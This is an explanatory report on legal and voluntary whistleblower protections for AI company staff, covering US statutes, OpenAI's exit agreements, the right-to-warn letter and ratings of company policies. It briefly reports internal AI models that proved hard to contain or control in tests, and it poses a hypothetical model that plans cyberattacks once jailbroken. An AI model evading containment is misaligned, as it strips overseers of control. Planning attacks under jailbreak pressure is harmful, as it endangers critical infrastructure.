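# Whistleblower Protections for AI Developers, Contractors and Evaluators: Legal Mandates and Voluntary Commitments

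## What whistleblower protection is and where AI workers fall outside it

Whistleblower protection is the body of law that forbids employers from punishing people for reporting wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower is someone who learns of a problem through their work and reports it to a person or body able to act on it. The punishment, called retaliation, is often dismissal, but it can also be a demotion, a lawsuit, or the loss of equity or contracts. American whistleblower law goes back to 1778, when the Continental Congress declared it everyone's duty to report misconduct by people in the country's service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), such declarations came with no means of enforcement for many years. The framework that governs most federal workers today dates from 1978.

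The usual argument for whistleblower laws is that employees see trouble earlier than regulators do, but fear for their jobs keeps them quiet. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that this reasoning is particularly strong for AI, because the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks, and the US government had almost no power at the time to make developers hand over such information. But most whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI staff breaks no law. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, made that complaint in a 2024 open letter calling for a "right to warn".

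Suppose a tester at an AI company runs a routine safety evaluation on a new model (a hypothetical adapted from Bullock and Arnold). With a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's refusals), the model plans and executes cyberattacks that the tester believes could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and it publicly misdescribes the test results. The tester confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires the tester. Whether the firing is legal depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

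### The parts of a whistleblower law

Each whistleblower statute protects only reports that meet all its conditions on who makes the report, what it concerns, who receives it and what the whistleblower believes. A report that meets them is called a protected disclosure. Other provisions set out how employers may not retaliate, what each side must prove, and what a whistleblower who wins can receive.

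Protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 depends heavily on who makes the report, so two people who report the same thing can have different rights. The Act covers most current and former civil servants in the executive branch, as well as applicants for those jobs. It does not cover employees of government contractors or anyone at the FBI, the CIA or the National Security Agency, though separate provisions cover some of these people.

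Protection also depends on what the report is about. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, written for companies with publicly traded securities, protects reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, of violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, and of breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The list does not include dangerous products, even lethal ones. Safety testers face a further problem because finding dangers is their job. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, which campaigns for stronger laws, warns that American states do not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning reports that an employee makes as part of the job. An employer can argue that a tester who reported an alarming result was doing assigned work rather than whistleblowing.

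Whether a disclosure is protected depends on both its content and who receives it. Sarbanes-Oxley, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, protects employees who report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or other colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or state agencies.

The federal statutes protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting wrongdoing, even if they turn out to be mistaken. For civil servants, the test is whether a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out, could reasonably conclude that the agency had done wrong. Civil servants do not need definitive proof, and Congress made clear in 2012 that they do not lose protection because their motive is questionable. But someone who ignores a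 readily available innocent explanation may well fail the test.

Sarbanes-Oxley forbids an employer to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass, or in any other manner discriminate" in the terms of employment. This protection is broad, but it can come too late for the many AI workers in the United States who are foreign citizens and whose right to stay depends on their employer's sponsorship. AIWI points out that workers cannot consistently get a court order to stop a retaliatory visa decision before it takes effect, even when the retaliation is unlawful. Back pay awarded two years later does little to help a worker who has had to leave the country.

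A worker who gets this far must still connect the report with the punishment. Under many federal statutes, the worker must first show, on the balance of the evidence, that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer can then escape liability by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. This is a heavy burden, but some employers meet it. In *Stenson v. Department of Justice*, summarised in MSPB's *Case Report September 5 2025* (2025), a federal appeals court denied an employee relief despite protected disclosures because the department had proved that it would have acted the same way without them.

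An employee who wins a retaliation claim under Sarbanes-Oxley can get the job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The employee has only 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department reaches no final decision within 180 days of the filing, the employee may generally take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. No employment contract can waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

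### The federal patchwork

The United States has no general federal statute protecting private-sector employees from retaliation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research institute LawAI, describes a collection of statutes for particular industries and subjects, with separate ones for railway and food-processing workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employers generally, but it protects only complaints to OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. Some of these laws protect warnings of danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Railway workers, for instance, may report "hazardous safety or security conditions".

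Where no federal statute applies, workers have to rely on state law. California's general whistleblower statute is the most important for AI because most frontier developers have their headquarters there, but it covers only reports of lawbreaking. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established "public policy". This sometimes helps, but the doctrine varies by state, and even lawyers often cannot predict whether a given report will qualify. A bill written specifically for AI insiders, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is pending in Congress. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) calls it the first of its kind at the federal level.

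Civil servants are much better protected. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of any violation of law, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or gross waste of funds. It also covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so it protects warnings of serious, concrete harm even when nobody has broken the law. A separate statute protects almost the same range of reports by employees of federal contractors and grantees, whom the Act does not cover.

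A recent case over an AI tool shows how the public-sector rule works in practice, although the court decided less than the headlines might suggest. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a technologist who joined the Department of Veterans Affairs in October 2020, on a government fellowship, to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department expected an AI tool to cut decision times by three to five days and save $1.5 million in labour. The fellow tested the tool and found that it gave wrong predictions. His larger analysis, of 716,000 claims, found that the tool slowed claims by five days on average and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

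He told his supervisor in March 2021 and, with the department's approval, published a blog post in April. The department then repackaged the tool without changing its classifier and put it back into production. In May he went to the chief technology officer. By July the department had withdrawn the tool, conceding that it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The department removed him on July 7, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

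The Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal that hears such complaints, dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction. On September 22, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that he had made detailed and plausible allegations of gross mismanagement. Heelan explains in *MSPB Must Determine Jurisdiction Over IRA Claims On Face Of Complainant's Allegations* that the Board must decide whether to hear a case based on the worker's allegations alone, without weighing the agency's evidence. After more than five years, the fellow has established that he can have a hearing, but the court has not found that the department retaliated. He still has to prove that his reports contributed to his removal, and the department may still show that it would have let him go regardless.

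The ruling also rested on mismanagement rather than danger to the public, so it reveals little about how courts would treat a warning about a hazardous model. Still, an engineer who told a private company that its AI product was slow, inaccurate and badly run would have no comparable federal claim, because federal law mostly leaves gross mismanagement of a private business to the business itself.

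### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The federal laws most likely to help an AI company's staff are financial laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. These two differ on who must receive the report. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property trust Digital Realty, said that the company fired him in 2014 shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He sued under Dodd-Frank. In February 2018, the ABA Journal reported, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in an opinion by Justice Ginsburg. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a securities violation to the SEC, and Somers had reported only to senior management.

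Employees who report a problem only internally are still covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes, provided they file a complaint with the Department of Labor in time. This is a little perverse, because companies generally want staff to raise problems internally first, yet those who do so have weaker protection than those who go straight to the regulator.

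In *Murray v. UBS Securities*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in February 2024 that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but nothing more about the employer's state of mind. A jury had found that UBS dismissed Murray in breach of the Act and awarded $903,300 in damages. Legal fees came to nearly $1.77 million more, according to Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation, Part One*. An appeals court set the verdict aside because the judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court reversed that decision and sent the case back.

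How much *Murray* changed is debatable. Holland & Knight's *No Retaliatory Intent Required?* (2024) reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that the Court used "retaliatory intent" to mean hostility towards the report and that the statute still prohibits only intentional discrimination. That seems right, but the ruling still matters because hostility is very hard to prove. A manager may remove a whistleblower without any ill will, only because clients have become nervous, and after *Murray* the lack of ill will is no defence. The decision also matters outside finance, since a dozen or so other federal whistleblower statutes use the same standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024).

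When an AI developer lists its shares on a stock market, its employees gain protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, which applies to companies with registered securities. They then have a federal claim if the company punishes them for reporting suspected fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Google's employees already have this protection because its parent company is publicly traded. A listing makes less difference under Dodd-Frank, which defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a securities violation to the SEC, whether or not their employer is listed.

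A safety warning alone is still not a protected disclosure. Staff at listed companies qualify only if what they report implicates securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Securities fraud involves deceiving investors, so a developer that truthfully announces that its new model can plan cyberattacks and has thin safeguards has not committed it, however dangerous the model is. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes AI staff trying to make their concerns relevant to securities legislation because they have no better option. This is difficult for an engineer who understands software exploits but may not know what investors would consider material.

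### The tester under federal law

If the tester were a civil servant evaluating the model for a federal agency, a report to the agency's inspector general would have a good chance of being protected. The danger is serious, the test results make it specific, and an informed outsider could reasonably agree with the tester about it. The Act excludes the National Security Agency, so a tester there would have to rely on other statutes.

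At a listed developer, the tester's case depends on the company having misdescribed the test results. The tester would argue that the public statements misled investors, and would need to have reasonably believed that they amounted to one of the kinds of fraud listed in Sarbanes-Oxley. A report to any federal regulatory agency would be enough under that statute, but Dodd-Frank would require a report to the SEC. If the company had released the same model and said nothing about the tests, the tester would find it much harder to identify a fraud to report and might have no claim.

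A developer that sells to the government may also count as a federal contractor, and the contractor statute covers substantial and specific dangers. This could be the tester's best federal argument. It is uncertain how far the statute covers a danger in the company's ordinary commercial products rather than its government work. The tester would also have to report the danger to a recipient that qualifies under the statute.

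The remaining case is a tester at a privately held developer with no government contracts. The industry statutes do not apply, and a cyberattack on someone else's power grid is not a workplace hazard. The company may not have broken the law either. Bullock and Arnold suppose that an enterprising prosecutor might successfully prosecute it after a disaster, but they consider the illegality highly uncertain beforehand, when a warning would be useful. They doubt that a tester dismissed in these circumstances would have any legal recourse.

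## What AI companies' contracts forbid and their policies promise

Because few laws protect them, staff at private AI developers depend heavily on documents their employers write. Employment and exit contracts limit what staff may disclose, while internal policies prohibit retaliation and offer ways to report problems. The contracts usually include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing confidential information. Some also include a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

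### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept both restrictions and made their equity depend on it. The company paid staff partly in equity units that vested, or became theirs to keep, as they stayed. In May 2024, the news site Vox began publishing details of what happened to these units when someone left.

OpenAI gave departing employees a letter saying that anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who wrote that the agreement also barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the NDA existed would break it. In return, employees received only equity they had already earned.

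OpenAI could also hurt an employee without cancelling their units. The units did not trade on a stock market, so staff could normally sell them only when the company organised a sale, and the documents gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Someone shut out of those sales would own units that were valuable on paper but very hard to sell.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. Those who signed could not explain why they had gone quiet, so an outsider might easily have mistaken their silence for satisfaction.

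OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. But some of the documents containing it reportedly carried his signature, along with those of the chief strategy officer and the former head of personnel, though this does not prove that he read every clause. His assurance that OpenAI had never used the power is a weak defence in any case, because an employee with a week to decide could not know that the company would not carry out its threat.

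OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from existing ones, except where the company had made the same promise in return. It kept its confidentiality agreements. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

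These decisions by individual companies did not make such clauses illegal. Bullock and Arnold point out that any developer could still propose equally broad terms to its staff. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued.

### The "right to warn"

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter calling for a right to warn. Besides complaining about gaps in the law, they objected that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

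1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about its technology in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
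4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle, which exposes a company to little more than embarrassment. The fourth is far more demanding, because a company that accepted it would have to let a former employee disclose confidential information whenever that person reasonably decided that its internal process had failed. The signatories tried to limit this by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, and a company and its critics are likely to disagree.

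### Legal limits on gag clauses

For AI workers, the most useful restriction on such contracts is SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC does not have to show that the wording silenced anyone. In the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a restrictive confidentiality statement. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from coming forward. Privately held companies must also comply. One of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements required employees to give up any whistleblower award.

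In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC had already penalised other companies for the sort of wording alleged. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The Information notes that OpenAI has since dropped the requirement to sign in order to keep vested equity.

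The rule protects only a narrow set of disclosures. If the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example had signed a broad NDA before leaving a developer, the company could not use it to stop the tester from telling the SEC that misleading test results might have deceived investors. But the rule would not protect the tester for taking the same results to a cybersecurity agency or a newspaper.

The Department of Justice also has a pilot programme that pays whistleblowers for information. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), whistleblowers get credit only for reporting misconduct the department does not already know about, so employees are more likely to report without first telling their company. The law firm adds that the programme increases the risk of criminal consequences for companies accused of interfering with whistleblowers.

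Labour law also limits what these contracts can forbid. The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* in 2023 that an employer can break the law just by offering a severance agreement whose confidentiality and non-disparagement terms would make employees give up those rights. The Board has also found such clauses at Meta illegal, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the Board's interpretation of the Act tends to shift as presidents appoint new members.

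The bigger difficulty for safety researchers is that the Act may not cover them or their warnings. It excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors, which rules out many people who lead research teams. Complaints about unsafe offices or punishing hours clearly concern working conditions, but a warning that a model could help someone attack a power grid may not.

Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, illustrates how a non-disparagement agreement can still restrict what a former employee says. She wrote *Careless People*, a critical memoir about the company. Meta claimed that she had broken an agreement she signed when she left, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her seniority may well put her outside the labour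 law that protects more junior staff.

### Disputed dismissals

Contracts are only part of the risk. Current employees can lose their jobs after raising a concern, and outsiders often cannot establish why.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security against foreign espionage and shared it with board members. He said the company made clear when it fired him that the memo was a major reason. The company also cited an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said this was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive details. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to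 his dismissal.

Even as Aschenbrenner describes it, his conduct might violate OpenAI's current rules. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, with no general exception for consulting outside experts. If the document still counted as confidential after his edits, sharing it could be misconduct even if he acted in good faith.

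In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned feature to let ChatGPT produce erotica and had raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

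The timing is somewhat suspicious, but an employer can have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has recently raised a concern. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence about who made the decision, when, and what they knew, and the company holds most of that evidence. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation itself sends a message to remaining staff, which seems plausible even if OpenAI's account is true.

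A former DeepMind engineer has claimed at a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for expressing his opinions, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It contrasts these with six earlier cases in which the whistleblowers eventually went public, sometimes after most of a decade.

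A larger group, of more than two dozen sources, told Axios in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, those models had been hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training more powerful models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

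Two dozen sources cannot show how common these fears are among thousands of employees. But their accounts suggest that people with serious concerns still see a reason to go to the press, even though both companies have internal reporting channels. This is risky because most whistleblower statutes do not cover disclosures to journalists, and either company could treat such a disclosure as a breach of confidentiality.

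### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI has the most detailed public whistleblowing policy of any leading AI developer. It published a three-page version in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. The policy applies to employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Its general definition of who is covered does not mention former employees, but an EU appendix includes them where EU law requires it.

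These people may report "misconduct", which includes workplace dangers and breaches of law or company policy. They may also report "AI Safety Concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, third parties or society. Examples include gaps in testing before a launch and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief, the same standard as in the federal statutes. The policy covers much more subject matter than most of those statutes, because a person raising an AI safety concern does not have to identify a violation of law.

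OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, Legal or Compliance. The company encourages them to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion first, but they may go to Compliance at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, a reporting system that lets them stay anonymous while exchanging messages with Compliance. The company says it has no access to metadata that would identify them.

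OpenAI handles the two categories very differently. For misconduct reports, an investigation team gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or policy. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. In some cases, including retaliation complaints, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

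A safety concern gets a review, which the policy expressly distinguishes from a formal investigation. Compliance and subject-matter experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety and security committee. They may also conclude that the company has made a business or policy decision with the right people involved.

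If the tester in the earlier example, whose employer released a model with weak safeguards, worked at OpenAI and reported the safeguards, Compliance might find that executives knew about the weakness and had accepted the risk. The process would then have worked as designed without changing the release. Publishing false test results would probably count as misconduct, because it could break the law, so a report about it would be more likely to lead to an investigation.

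The tester could also go outside the company. OpenAI says its personnel may report to any law-enforcement or regulatory agency, or to Congress, without giving notice, and that it will not retaliate if they do so in good faith. The policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. It treats unauthorised media leaks as misconduct, although the EU appendix recognises that European law protects public disclosures in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. OpenAI (2026) also says that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

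Contractors have the same promise against retaliation, but OpenAI tells them to report first to the company that employs them, unless the matter involves OpenAI's own employees or is an emergency.

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI, which said it was already working on a revision. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines.

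Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's earlier reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a whistleblower sued. OpenAI's compliance team now has the central role, but AIWI says it is unclear how independent that team is from Legal, human resources and senior executives. The policy also has no appeal process and offers no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI also doubts that staff could enforce the policy's promises in court where no statute backs them.

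OpenAI's policy only partly meets the requests in the right-to-warn letter. The letter asked for anonymous access to the board itself and to an independent organisation. OpenAI has created an anonymous channel, but Compliance receives the reports and decides whether the board will see them. OpenAI also makes no general promise not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information after the internal process has failed.

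### What the other companies promise

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's framework for managing the risks of its most capable models. The company handles other misconduct, including most violations of law, under an unpublished internal policy.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the original version of the policy. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, but it also appears to let research partners and evaluation organisations report. AIWI was still trying to find out how far the policy covers them and Anthropic's contractors. People can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, an outside supplier. Reports go to the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they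 concern that officer.

Under this arrangement, reports go to someone who understands the framework but is also responsible for making it work and may be slow to see its failures. Sending complaints about the officer to the president helps only when the person reporting can tell that the officer is at fault. Anthropic has since expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It tells staff in its policy that they have a right to report to outside authorities, but the Future of Life Institute found no protection in the policy for disclosures to the media.

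Google DeepMind relies partly on Google's public code of conduct, which lists where employees and the extended workforce, including contractors, can take concerns about violations, and which prohibits retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, Google said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Without the full text of those policies, outsiders cannot check who investigates a report about a dangerous model, or what happens if the investigator's own managers approved the model.

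Meta gives its personnel a whistleblower and complaint policy and summarises it in its public code of conduct. People can report through an online integrity line. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. Employees could report anonymously, and the reports would eventually reach an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Those executives may have approved the decision an employee is questioning, so the governance team's independence would be important.

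xAI publishes no whistleblower policy either. It has said that employees have protections allowing them to tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". That is narrower than it may sound, because a slowly developing danger, or a serious failure in testing, might not count as imminent. xAI described some internal channels and protections in an earlier survey, but staff and outsiders have no public document that sets out the terms.

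Microsoft's code of conduct lets employees raise concerns anonymously and prohibits retaliation. The Future of Life Institute, which does not grade Microsoft, names it with Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, for instance by publishing yearly statistics. Such statistics can show whether people use a system and how often the company acts on their reports. A general corporate system may still handle disputes over model safety poorly if its investigators lack the expertise to judge the evidence.

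### How outsiders grade the policies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features of a whistleblowing system, using published policies and companies' survey responses. A feature received zero if the institute had no information about it. The overall score is the average of five category scores.

| Company | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | System oversight | AI-specific provisions | Overall |
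|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and the French developer Mistral each scored 0.5, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The order of the top three means little. For example, OpenAI received no points for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy plainly describes it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google's score is harder to interpret than the others because it depends largely on survey answers rather than a published policy, and employees cannot hold the company to wording that nobody outside it has seen.

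The weakness in system oversight is more informative because it is consistent. No company received points for measuring how well its system works or having it independently certified. Meta's score of 2 comes entirely from staff training. No company got credit for monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, which matters because a hostile manager can wait a few months before giving a bad performance review.

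The index also gives each company a letter grade for governance and accountability. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades reflect corporate structure as well as whistleblowing, and the reviewers considered how companies had treated people who spoke up. Meta did worse than its written policy would suggest, partly because it was enforcing its non-disparagement agreement against Wynn-Williams. The reviewers also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records were inconsistent with their policies. Some of that judgement rests on disputed allegations, including those about Beiermeister's dismissal.

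### The campaign for published policies

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, academics and lawyers. It asked developers to publish their whistleblowing policies first, and then data on how their whistleblowing systems are used and with what outcomes. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. By December 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies among the six companies AIWI was tracking, and Anthropic's was partial.

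AIWI has a good practical argument for publication. According to AIWI, 75% of the people behind successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. Most whistleblowers start inside their company, so people who report internally would make up most retaliation cases even if internal reporting carried no additional risk. The second figure therefore does not mean that 95% of them suffer retaliation. The gap between the two percentages may indicate some added risk, but they describe different groups and come from securities cases rather than AI safety.

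Much less is known about AI workers. AIWI says many employees learn that their company has a whistleblowing system only when it is too late, but it gives no figure. AIWI and Coventry University have developed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what discourages them and how their companies evaluate reports. The survey was still open in June 2026. Because participation is voluntary and respondents need not name their employer, the results may reveal common obstacles without showing how widespread they are at any particular company.

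## Whether company promises can replace a law

Several leading AI developers promise not to punish staff who report problems. A statute could still add protection, because an employee whose company breaks its promise would have to go to court, and American courts disagree about when such promises are binding.

### Suing on the promise

Most American employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time, for any reason that no law or contract forbids. California presumes that a job is at will if it has no fixed term. An employee who wants to enforce a no-retaliation policy therefore has to show that it became part of a contract, or that the law binds the company to it for some other reason.

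A policy can become part of an implied contract, which a court infers from the parties' conduct, even if nobody signed it. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000). John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for over 20 years when it closed his six-person unit and let him go. The court held that long service and good reviews did not entitle him to keep his job, but that Bechtel's written personnel policies might have given him some enforceable rights. Bechtel had also told employees in writing that they had no guarantee of continued work. The court held that such a disclaimer is evidence against a contract but does not settle the question.

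An AI researcher who has signed a letter accepting at-will employment could face a bigger obstacle than a handbook disclaimer. Employers often ask new hires to sign such letters, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes that an employee who has signed one cannot override it with a contrary implied understanding. In *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, the California Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's view that the words "at any time" in a signed letter left room for an implied promise to dismiss the employee only for cause. The researcher could respond that a company can keep its general right to dismiss people while giving up the right to do so for one particular reason. That seems a fair reading of a no-retaliation policy, but the researcher would still have to persuade a court.

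In other states, much depends on the wording of the promise. *Protecting Whistleblowers by Contract* (Moberly, 2008) reviewed lawsuits over promises in corporate ethics codes. A federal court in Colorado treated a policy telling employees to report violations "without fear of reprisal" as a binding promise. West Virginia's highest court refused to enforce a coal company's assurance that "no disciplinary or other retaliatory action will be taken", which it considered merely aspirational, although the wording seems about as clear as the company could have made it.

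Courts also differ on whether a disclaimer defeats a company's promise. New York courts have upheld some explicit promises, but the state's highest court sided with the telephone company NYNEX because a disclaimer appeared on the page facing its promise. In a 2015 case described in Barnes & Thornburg's *When Is a Disclaimer Not a Disclaimer*, a federal court in Washington, D.C. let a former employee sue over a whistleblower policy despite a valid disclaimer in the handbook, finding the two "rationally at odds".

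An employee without a contract may be able to use promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it. Reliance is often hard to prove. Washington's Supreme Court accepted in 2005 that an employee could sue over a specific no-retaliation promise, but only if the employee knew about it and stayed in the job because of it. An AI researcher who discovers the company's policy after losing the job would fail that test, while one who read it beforehand and kept a record of relying on it would have a better chance.

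A promise can also help an employee whom the company sues. AIWI reports that Anthropic said it would not enforce existing non-disparagement terms against employees who raise safety concerns. If Anthropic sued one of them anyway, the employee could cite that statement as a defence.

A successful contract claim can fill a gap in the statutes. Moberly describes a research analyst at Calyon Securities who said the firm fired him for reporting breaches of securities law. The court rejected his Sarbanes-Oxley claim because Calyon was not publicly traded, but it let him sue over a no-retaliation promise in the firm's compliance manual. Staff at privately held AI developers could try the same kind of claim. They would also have more time, since most states allow at least four years to sue on a written contract.

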